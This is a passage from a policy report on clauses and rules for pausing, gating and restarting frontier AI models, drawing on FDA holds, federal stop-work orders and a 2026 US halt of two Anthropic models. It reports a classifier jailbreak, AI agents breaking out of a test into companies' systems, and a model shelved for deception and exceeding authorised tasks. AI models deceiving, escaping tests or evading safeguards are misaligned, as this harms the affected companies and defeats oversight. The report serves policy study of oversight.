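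The parties should agree on the restart condition before the trigger takes effect. During a pause, the developer is losing money every day, and the evaluator may be under pressure from the developer's customers. The burden of a pause usually falls on the developer and on people waiting for the model, but a clause can shift some of it to the overseer. An overseer that bears none of the burden may order a pause too readily. Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside Anthropic suggests that a developer will fight over the trigger if it bears the whole burden.

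### The federal stop-work order

The US government has long used a standard clause, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Stop-Work Order* (1989), to stop work it is paying for. The contracting officer, who manages the contract for the government, can halt all or part of the work at any time by written order. The order lasts up to 90 days, or longer if the contractor agrees. Within that time the officer must either cancel the order or terminate the work. If the officer does neither, the contractor resumes work when the order expires.

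The clause contains no trigger, so the officer does not have to show that the contractor did anything wrong, or even give a reason. Contractors can accept such a broad power because the government compensates them when it uses it. If the stoppage raises the contractor's costs or delays the work, the officer must adjust the price, the schedule or both. The contractor must keep its costs down during the stoppage and normally has 30 days after it ends to claim the adjustment. If the government then terminates the work for default, the contractor still recovers the reasonable costs of the stoppage.

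AI commitments have no equivalent of the forced choice between cancelling and terminating. METR's original proposal accepted that a developer might pause indefinitely, and later frameworks set no deadline for deciding what happens to a paused model. The payment rule would be harder to adopt. If a government compensated Tern's developer for every day of delay, it would be rewarding the developer for a filter that failed. The government could instead pay only when a retest showed that the alarm had been false, which would still make the overseer careful about raising one.

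An order that lapses after 90 days suits a buyer, because if the government neglects to act in time, the contractor only resumes building something the government had already agreed to buy. Neglect would be much more dangerous with Tern, so drug regulation is a better model there.

### The FDA clinical hold

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can impose a clinical hold to delay a proposed trial or suspend one under way. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) sets out the procedure, and the current text in the government's online edition, the eCFR, is the same in all relevant respects.

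Unlike a contracting officer, the FDA needs a ground to impose a hold. For the earliest human trials, the grounds include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, unqualified investigators, and a misleading briefing document for those investigators. The FDA can also impose a hold because the company has not supplied enough information to assess the risks, so it does not have to prove that a drug is dangerous. For later trials, it can also impose a hold if the plan is clearly unfit to meet its objectives.

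The information ground would have applied to Anthropic when it could not show from its biology tests whether the risk was low or high. Under the FDA's approach, that uncertainty would be a reason to wait. Anthropic took a precaution of this kind when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, but no overseer could have required it to.

The FDA normally tries to settle the problem with the company before it orders a hold, unless patients face immediate and serious risk. It can give the order by telephone but must send a written explanation within 30 days. Under an internal FDA policy, only a division director or acting director may impose, keep or lift a hold, so the company knows who decides. Once the company has answered every deficiency in the FDA's letter and asked for the hold's removal, the FDA has 30 calendar days to lift or maintain the hold and give its reasons.

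If the FDA misses that date, the hold continues until the FDA tells the company that it is over. The company can ask for reconsideration, take procedural complaints to an ombudsman and suggest that the agency consult outside experts. If every trial stays on hold for a year, the FDA may declare the application inactive, and it may terminate an application that has been inactive for five years. The rule provides no compensation for any of this.

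During a hold on a running trial, the company cannot enrol new patients and should take existing patients off the drug, but the FDA can let them continue if stopping would endanger them. An AI overseer would face a similar problem if it paused a model that hospitals or power companies were already using to defend their networks. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* also lists, as an example, a hold on a study that would give every subject an unpredictable drug at the same time.

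A separate rule in the same regulations requires the company itself to discontinue dangerous trials within five working days of deciding that its drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk. It must also tell the FDA, the ethics boards and the investigators, and send the FDA a full report. AI developers' safety frameworks contain similar pledges, and under California's Senate Bill 53 the state attorney general can seek civil penalties from a large developer that breaks its own framework. But the developer writes the framework, so it can leave out a deadline like the one in the drug rule.

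The clinical hold combines stated grounds, written reasons, a deadline for the overseer and a default that protects the public. No developer's commitment to an overseer has all of these. The FDA's timetable would need to be shorter for AI, though, because thirty days to explain a hold and another thirty to answer a response could use up most of one developer's lead over the next.

### Two pauses that developers imposed on themselves

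After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused its reinforcement learning training, slowed other development and stopped work on its next Astra model, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. Anthropic's pause came later, and no incident triggered it. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a set of voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The main step was to delay pretraining the company's next model. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI, gives the terms, and the Japanese outlet Mynavi News adds details of what continued.

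| Part | OpenAI, after July 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 to January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The break-in by its own agents | A wish for stronger security and better alignment before the next model |
| Scope | Reinforcement learning training and work on the next Astra model | Pretraining of the next model; smaller research projects continued |
| Who decided | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Length | No limit in Holland & Knight's account | At least six weeks |
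| Default when time runs out | None, without a limit | Pretraining starts unless Anthropic extends the delay |
| Restart condition | OpenAI's own judgment | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress on safety and security |
| Who bore the cost | OpenAI | Anthropic |

Each company set its own restart condition, and no US overseer had the legal power to make it stricter. Perez notes that Congress has created no federal regime for stopping AI systems, and that state AI laws require reports and assessments but do not grant the power to interrupt a system.

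Anthropic says that during its pause it has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and is moving more than 100 others, Mynavi News reports. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that the company has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. But it has not published a number, such as the share of simulated thefts its defences must stop, that would oblige it to wait until February if it fell short. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company acted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", but without a published number, nobody else can tell when it has reached that standard.

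Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* goes further and objects that outsiders cannot verify the pause at all, because they never saw the original November date and will not see when pretraining begins. The article also notes that Anthropic had told prospective investors of a delay of "more than a month" in its October 26 stock market filing, well before it presented the delay as a safety measure. The article admits that the filing partly answers the complaint about verification. A false statement to investors carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did delay something. METR's embedded researchers may also be able to see whether a training run has started. Neither the filing nor METR's access affects Anthropic's freedom to decide when it is satisfied.

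It is hard to judge how much the delay hurts Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close, so the rise does not show what investors thought of the delay.

Anthropic paused nine months after dropping its pledge to pause unilaterally, so a developer evidently does not need a clause to stop. The clause matters when the developer wants to restart and someone else thinks it should not.

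### Proposals for an outside power to stop

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the US government should be able to block a model's deployment after a third party had tested it. He limited this power to unacceptable risks in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He compared the proposal to aviation, where an unsafe aircraft does not get permission to fly.

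A draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, which Politico obtained in October, set a much higher bar for stopping a model. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other federal agency could suspend a model independently. The developer could pay the evaluator directly, as long as the fee did not depend on the findings.

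Tern shows how much the word "imminent" matters. On March 1 it is an unreleased model that has broken into fourteen simulated networks, with a filter that lets through a fifth of attack requests. Commerce would have to persuade a judge that real damage above $1 billion was imminent. The developer would reply that the model had broken into simulated networks, not real companies, and that most customers are not criminals. The judge might still order a suspension, but the failed test alone would not be enough. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic promised revisions, but UA.News, citing Semafor, says they concern the bill's effect on state laws, which is a different complaint.

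One serious argument for involving a judge is that a court would require evidence and give the developer a hearing. When the US government stopped two Anthropic models in June with an export-control order, it disclosed no specific national-security finding. The hearing could still come after the pause. The FDA imposes a hold, explains it and then considers objections, and a statute could let an AI agency do the same, with a judge reviewing the order within days. The rival FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

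Amodei's November principles are far broader than the October draft. In Mynavi News' summary, the authorities could stop training and internal use as well as release, under clear procedures, if testing showed an unacceptable risk. They could also stop a model that reached a set level of ability without matching safety and security. UA.News reports that Amodei would have the relevant agency set those thresholds. He also wants a waiting period before a powerful new model helps to build the next one. Under these principles, the authorities could stop Tern because it failed its test, without having to forecast deaths or damage.

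The November principles are an outline for legislation, and much depends on what the "clear procedures" turn out to be. Mowshowitz supports mandatory testing but doubts that the tests and audits would have any real force, and thinks Anthropic should explain how to give them some. Others consider any such power inadequate. Representative Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on AI that people cannot control, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to impose one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A ban would make the restart condition unnecessary, but for anyone who expects paused models to return, that condition is the part of the principles that most needs detail.

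### A specimen clause

A pause clause for Tern's filter could copy the clinical hold's default and the stop-work order's final choice. The numbers here are illustrative.

1. **Trigger.** The pause begins if the filter lets through more than 20 of 2,000 attack requests (1 percent), if anyone reports a serious attack involving Tern, or if the developer is more than seven days late with a required test.
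2. **Scope.** The developer stops releasing Tern, using it internally and training other models on its output. It may continue to repair the filter.
3. **Decision.** An evaluator whom the overseer appoints decides when the pause begins and ends.
4. **Length.** The developer files a repair plan within 14 days. If Tern has not passed a retest after 60 days, the pause continues in 30-day extensions, and the evaluator publishes reasons for each. After 180 days the evaluator must either clear Tern or reject it permanently.
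5. **Restart.** The filter lets through no more than 20 of 2,000 new attack requests. The evaluator reports the result within ten days.
6. **Cost.** The developer bears its own losses and pays the overseer a fixed fee for each retest.

Tern's filter blocks 80 percent of attacks, so on March 1 it lets through about 400 of the 2,000 requests, and the pause begins. The plan is due on March 15, the original release date. The first extension would start on April 30, and the evaluator would have to make a final choice by August 28.

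A developer could try to game every part of the clause. It could avoid the trigger by releasing a lightly altered model under another name and arguing that Tern's result did not apply to it. The clause should therefore cover any model that the developer derives from Tern. The developer could also abuse the exemption for repairs by continuing to improve Tern's hacking skills and calling the work research for the filter. Tech Trenches makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's voluntary waiting period between models, because Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research.

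The developer cannot choose a friendlier evaluator, but it can offer the evaluator's staff better jobs or control which records they see. It can also file a two-page plan on day 14 just to meet the deadline. To prevent this kind of filing, the specimen clause needs the FDA's rule, under which the agency's own 30-day clock starts only when it has a complete response. Because the pause continues by default, delivering records late mostly hurts the developer. If the pause instead lapsed on day 60, the developer's best move might be to deliver ten thousand pages of test records on day 59.

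A developer could game the retest by repeating it and keeping the best result. Suppose engineers improve the filter until it lets through 1.2 percent of attack requests, still above the 1 percent limit. It would let through an average of 24 requests in a sample of 2,000, but about 24 percent of the time it would let through 20 or fewer by chance and pass. With five retests, each using new requests, the developer would have roughly a 75 percent chance of passing at least once with the same filter. Pooling the five samples and allowing 100 failures in 10,000 requests would cut that chance to about 3 percent. A filter as weak as Tern's original one would fail every time under either rule, so repeated testing mainly helps a developer that is close to the limit.

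The cost rule gives the developer a reason to sign up hospitals and power companies for early access before the official test. The overseer would then have to cut them off to enforce the pause, and might hesitate. The overseer could follow the FDA's example by letting existing users continue where withdrawal would put people at risk, while barring new ones. But the rule also gives the developer an honest way to protect itself. If it tests Tern in early January instead of on March 1, it has two months to repair the filter and pass a retest, and can still release the model on March 15.

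## What happened when the US government stopped two models and negotiated their return?

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export-control law to force Anthropic to take two models off the market. No pause clause was in force at the time. The government and Anthropic negotiated the terms of the models' return in private over the next 18 days.

### The launch and the order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, which is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for the general public and had heavy safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected cyber defenders. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before launch.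 Fable 5's main protection was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. To leave a margin for error, Anthropic tuned them strictly enough that they also blocked many harmless requests.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, bypassed the classifiers and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration.

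Accounts of what happened next conflict. According to David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort, after it refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Politico also reported that Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and called the order a misunderstanding.

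The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The requirement applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to sources cited in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

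### The legal basis and the stated reasons

Export controls normally stop a company from sending goods or technical information abroad without a licence. The Commerce Department can impose them overnight, without public consultation, by sending a single company a private "is informed" letter. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein writes that nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before.

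Lutnick cited a regulation on exports that pose "an unacceptable risk" of reaching foreign military intelligence, as quoted by Gizmodo. He also cited a statute that permits interim controls on emerging technology. According to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. But Lutnick did not explain what those users could do with Fable 5 and did not mention cybersecurity.

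It is also unclear whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export, since the user receives text, not the model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules and said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law was insufficient. Rozenshtein considers the government's authority plausible, most clearly for the weights and arguably for outputs that would help someone build a cyberweapon.

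No court has settled the question. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company, sued on June 23 to have the order struck down. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the company.

Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the jailbreak more than the law. It reported that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. It also stressed that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company argued that if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a product, no developer could release a new model. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but more than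 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter that also called the threat overstated.

Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that officials were also worried about Mythos partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. A developer can address a jailbreak with a better classifier, diversion to foreign spies by checking who its users are, and an unsuitable partner by removing it from the list. Anthropic could not tell from the June 12 letter which of these measures would bring its models back.

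### Eighteen days of negotiation

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at Commerce on June 15. Tom Brown, a co-founder, met Lutnick during the talks while Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Their unnamed sources said that officials had promised to lift the restrictions once the government's security concerns were addressed. This promise was a kind of restart condition, but it was private, and only the government could decide when Anthropic had met it. Lutnick's letter had included instructions for applying for a licence but no criteria for granting one.

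On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick to fill these gaps by June 26. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they requested the criteria for lifting the order, the timetable and the name of the decision-maker. They also asked whether Commerce had shown Anthropic the evidence and given it a chance to fix the problem first.

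On that day Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 listed American institutions and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, which makes sense if the government cared mainly about who had the model. Lutnick credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and with a commitment to work on protocols for releases. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that he kept the right to change the list at any time, and that it was not clear how Anthropic had dealt with the original concerns.

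Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. That figure resembles the target for Tern's filter, but Tern's developer knew the target before the test, and it covered every kind of attack request. Anthropic's figure covers only one technique, and the public first heard of it after the pause ended.

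Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgement applies to the old safeguards, it is unclear what had to change before the pause could end. Strong safeguards may still be too weak for an exceptionally capable model, but outsiders cannot tell whether that was the case here unless Commerce publishes its reasoning.

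### What Anthropic promised in return

Lutnick's letter of June 30 listed three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks proactively, to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports these commitments from a copy of the letter that Reuters saw.

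Anthropic described its side in more detail. It promised to give government partners early access to any new model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, and to the model's safeguards, along with staff to help test them. It will notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, and let them test the fixes. It also promised dedicated research teams, computing power for government testing, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard. These commitments include no deadline in days for notifying officials and no definition of a "significant" jailbreak.

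The order covered two models and one reported bypass, but Anthropic's commitments extend to models it had not yet built. Commerce can now respond to a broken commitment by restoring the licence requirement, a sanction that Anthropic's earlier testing agreement lacked. It can also restore the requirement even if Anthropic keeps every commitment, because Lutnick reserved the right to act "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls, guarantees no notice, hearing or appeal, and does not disclose the commitments' specific terms.

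Anthropic was losing revenue while it negotiated these terms. In May its sales were running at more than $47 billion a year, or about $129 million a day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). It lost only part of that because its other models stayed on sale, but it had also just filed for a stock market listing. Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* observed that a company can hardly go public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion with a key product off the market. In *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), the forecasting firm FutureSearch found that the order barely changed its central estimate of Anthropic's value but made very bad outcomes more likely.

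The government also had reasons to settle. A long ban could have shaken confidence in American AI companies, and European lawmakers were already complaining of a "kill switch" in Washington. But this damage built up slowly and was spread across the country, while the harm to Anthropic fell directly on the people negotiating for it.

### Effective leverage or arbitrary power

Defenders of the order can point out that in under three weeks the government obtained a repaired safeguard, a promise of early access to future models and a reporting duty. Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. CAISI's testing agreements could not have forced any of this. Other developers noticed too, and OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners at the government's request. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau that administers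 export controls, told a House committee in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal", according to S&P Global (2026).

The gain in safety is harder to establish than the leverage. Anthropic says its commitments partly continue nearly two years of work with the government. If Anthropic's tests are right, the new classifier blocks something attackers can still get from weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which stayed available throughout. Adam Gleave, who heads the safety research firm FAR.AI, told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market", and called the government's approach very ad hoc.

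Kessler's testimony supports the charge of improvisation. He said the order had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but they do not have to sign off on an "is informed" letter. Kessler denied that the order rested on a phone call from Jassy and said it followed the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said such assessments were CAISI's job. According to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026), he also described the controls as a step towards objective standards for the whole government.

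Politics makes the order even harder to interpret. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as vindication. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. None of this proves that Lutnick acted in bad faith, but other developers could reasonably conclude that their standing with the administration matters as much as their safeguards.

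Suppose Tern's developer studied the case before deciding how to spend its safety budget. It would learn to take credible reports of a bypass seriously and to answer officials promptly, especially if Sacks is right that Anthropic had a chance to avoid the order. Those lessons have some value, and after Fable's return Anthropic opened a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks and began setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock. But the developer would not learn whether to spend its next $10 million on a better filter, identity checks or vetting partners, or how weak a filter has to be before Commerce steps in. Anthropic had invested heavily in safeguards before the launch, and the government stopped its models anyway. Developers have little reason to improve their safeguards if the threat of being stopped seems unrelated to how good those safeguards are.

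### Whether Anthropic has kept its commitments

Lutnick, who imposed the controls, gave the clearest public verdict on Anthropic's conduct. "They've done what we asked," he said in an interview on September 1, reported in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). "They're back on the right side." The next day, Brown appeared beside him at a G20 meeting and praised a post by President Trump in favour of data centres. Lutnick's approval is evidence that Commerce was satisfied, but he did not say which commitments he had checked, and outsiders cannot compare Anthropic's conduct with terms they have not seen.

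Commerce had already had an early occasion to use the reserved power and had not restored the controls. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of three companies. This was arguably more serious than the Amazon jailbreak, because the agents entered real systems. House Democrats demanded an explanation, but the administration said very little in public, according to Business Standard's *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*. Anthropic may have reported the break-ins privately and satisfied officials that it had fixed the cause. It may also have been on better terms with them by then.

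In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that government actions and attitudes towards the company could still reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and damage its reputation. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported the warning on October 2, a month after Lutnick had said he trusted the company.

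## How do staged deployment rules work?

The Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 three days after its public launch, when Anthropic already had customers to disconnect. Staged deployment is meant to raise such disputes earlier, while few people have the model and little money depends on it. The developer releases the model in steps, and the model must meet a condition, called a gate, before each one.

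### Five stages and what can be undone

A new model can pass through up to five stages. In restricted internal use, a small team tests it on isolated computers. In wider internal use, employees across the company work with it every day, and some use it to develop the next model. In the third stage, the developer gives access to outside organisations it has vetted. With general access, anyone can use the model through an app or a programming interface, but the weights stay on the developer's computers. Once the developer releases the weights, anyone can download the model and run it.

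| Stage | What the developer can take back | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted internal use | The testers' access | Any damage the model did if it broke out of its test environment |
| Wider internal use | The employees' access | Code and research the model contributed to, perhaps including its successor |
| Vetted outside partners | The partners' access | What the partners learned, including flaws in other people's software |
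| General access | Everyone's access, as Anthropic showed in June | Attacks already carried out, and outputs that competitors copied to train their own models |
| Released weights | Nothing that anyone has downloaded | Every copy, from which users can strip the safeguards |

### What a gate needs

Every gate needs a test, someone to decide whether the model has passed, and a rule for returning to the previous stage. The plan for Tern had only the tests. Business customers were to get access after the fifty security firms had used Tern for a month without serious misuse, but the plan did not specify who would decide whether misuse was serious, or what would happen if serious misuse occurred a week after business customers got access. A rule for returning to the previous stage could limit access to the fifty firms again within 24 hours and restart the month. It would work better if the developer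 kept an older model running for the customers who lost access.

A test can also stop working as models improve. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview reached "at least" 16 hours, which is the upper end of what METR's tasks can measure, so nobody could have used those tasks to enforce a gate at 40 hours.

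### Three decisions from 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not offer it to the public, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about a dozen large companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to some 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. According to the model's system card, Anthropic had earlier spent 24 hours reviewing an early version's alignment before letting its own employees use it widely.

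Vetted access of this kind gives defenders a head start. In *What I learned this week*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that software could end up much more secure if Glasswing let the industry find and patch hidden flaws. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months by holding Mythos back from February to June. But Anthropic chose the partners and the date of the next step, so no outside party decided whether Glasswing could move from one stage to the next.

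OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, bases access on who the user is. People who verify their identity, and companies that apply for their security teams, get fewer refusals when they ask for help with defensive work. In April, OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less often, for users who pass stricter checks. If a user misbehaves, OpenAI can easily withdraw access by closing the account. But an identity check only establishes who someone is, and it doesn't protect against a thief who takes over an approved account. The government's reported worries about Mythos partners with links to China show that an overseer and a developer can also disagree about who deserves trust.

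OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra did not pass its release gate. On September 28, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests for both problems in its account of the later GPT-6.2 models. Some tests check whether a model hides the obstacles that kept it from finishing a task, and others check whether it bypasses an explicit denial or attacks systems outside its assignment.

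OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the failed test delayed it by weeks and didn't make it give up a whole generation of models. The decision was a smaller sacrifice as a result, but it is still good evidence that a developer will sometimes follow its own deployment rule when a release date is close. However, OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results itself. If the next model failed by a smaller margin or had no replacement nearly ready, no outsider could require OpenAI to make the same decision.

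### Waiting before a model builds its successor

A rule that restricts only a model's release still lets the developer use that model to build a better one. Amodei proposes a law under which developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later frontier models. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. He is worried about full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement, and that successor builds the next.

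Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait for each model that advances the frontier. Mynavi News explains that the wait gives human researchers time to study the model, which may still do security and safety research if Anthropic has judged it safe for internal use. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

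The wait delays the next model by less than the length of the wait, because researchers keep working with the old model in the meantime. Suppose Tern's successor would take 120 days to develop with existing tools, and Tern doubles the speed of the work. Without a wait, development takes 60 days. With a 14-day wait, the researchers work at the old speed for 14 days, then finish the remaining 106 days' worth of work in 53 days. The total is 67 days, seven more than without the wait. A 90-day wait would add 45 days. In general, waiting *w* days to use a model that multiplies research speed by *s* adds *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days, provided the researchers don't finish the successor before the wait ends. The delay gets closer to the full wait as models become more useful for research, which is also when the danger is greater.

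In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) says the offer is so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of runaway self-improvement from its most dangerous levels, which he considers optimistic. Six 14-day waits would then amount to a delay of at most 84 days, or 42 if each model only doubles the speed of research. Amodei calls the 14-day wait a small first step, and UA.News reports that he may lengthen it.

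A more basic weakness is that the wait ends after 14 days, whatever the researchers have found by then. Anthropic could still hold the model back if they found something alarming, but the rule does not require it to. The proposed law would be stronger here because an agency could extend the wait, but the agency would need to learn enough within 60 days to know that it should.

The LessWrong post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes a waiting period that is easier to check, because anyone could compare release dates against a calendar. Developers would agree on a minimum gap between frontier releases, starting at perhaps two weeks and growing by two weeks each time until it reached 12 or 24 weeks. They could shorten the gaps again if a competitor defected. But the gap applies only to public releases, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points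 out that holding models back from the public does not slow the growth of their capabilities. A developer could finish two generations of models internally during one 24-week gap.

### Limits on ability

Other proposals tie the gate to a model's capabilities. In September, Amodei suggested checkpoints where a model that reached a defined threshold would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance or be deployed, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. In November he preferred such thresholds to a cap on computing power, but he proposed no values for them.

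Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar proposal on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people's own abilities grow, but a developer could pass each one only by showing that it had sufficient safeguards. For the first limit, the main question would be how well people can see and understand what a model is doing (monitorability). They suggest measuring a model's ability by perplexity, alongside other evaluations.

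Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If a line of code has four tokens, and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, their product is 1/64. The perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, which is 1.04 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

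On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appear below 0.8. Its models began producing groundbreaking mathematical results after OpenAI upgraded to one that scored about 0.76. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki expects further abilities of this kind between 0.68 and 0.7 but does not know what they will be.

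That uncertainty is a reason to set a limit, but it also makes the limit hard to choose. If nobody can predict which dangerous ability will appear next, a limit on a general measure such as perplexity might stop a developer before a test for a specific ability would. A developer can also track perplexity during training, so it could stop before it had a finished model that could be misused. But any particular limit, such as 0.72, would be close to a guess.

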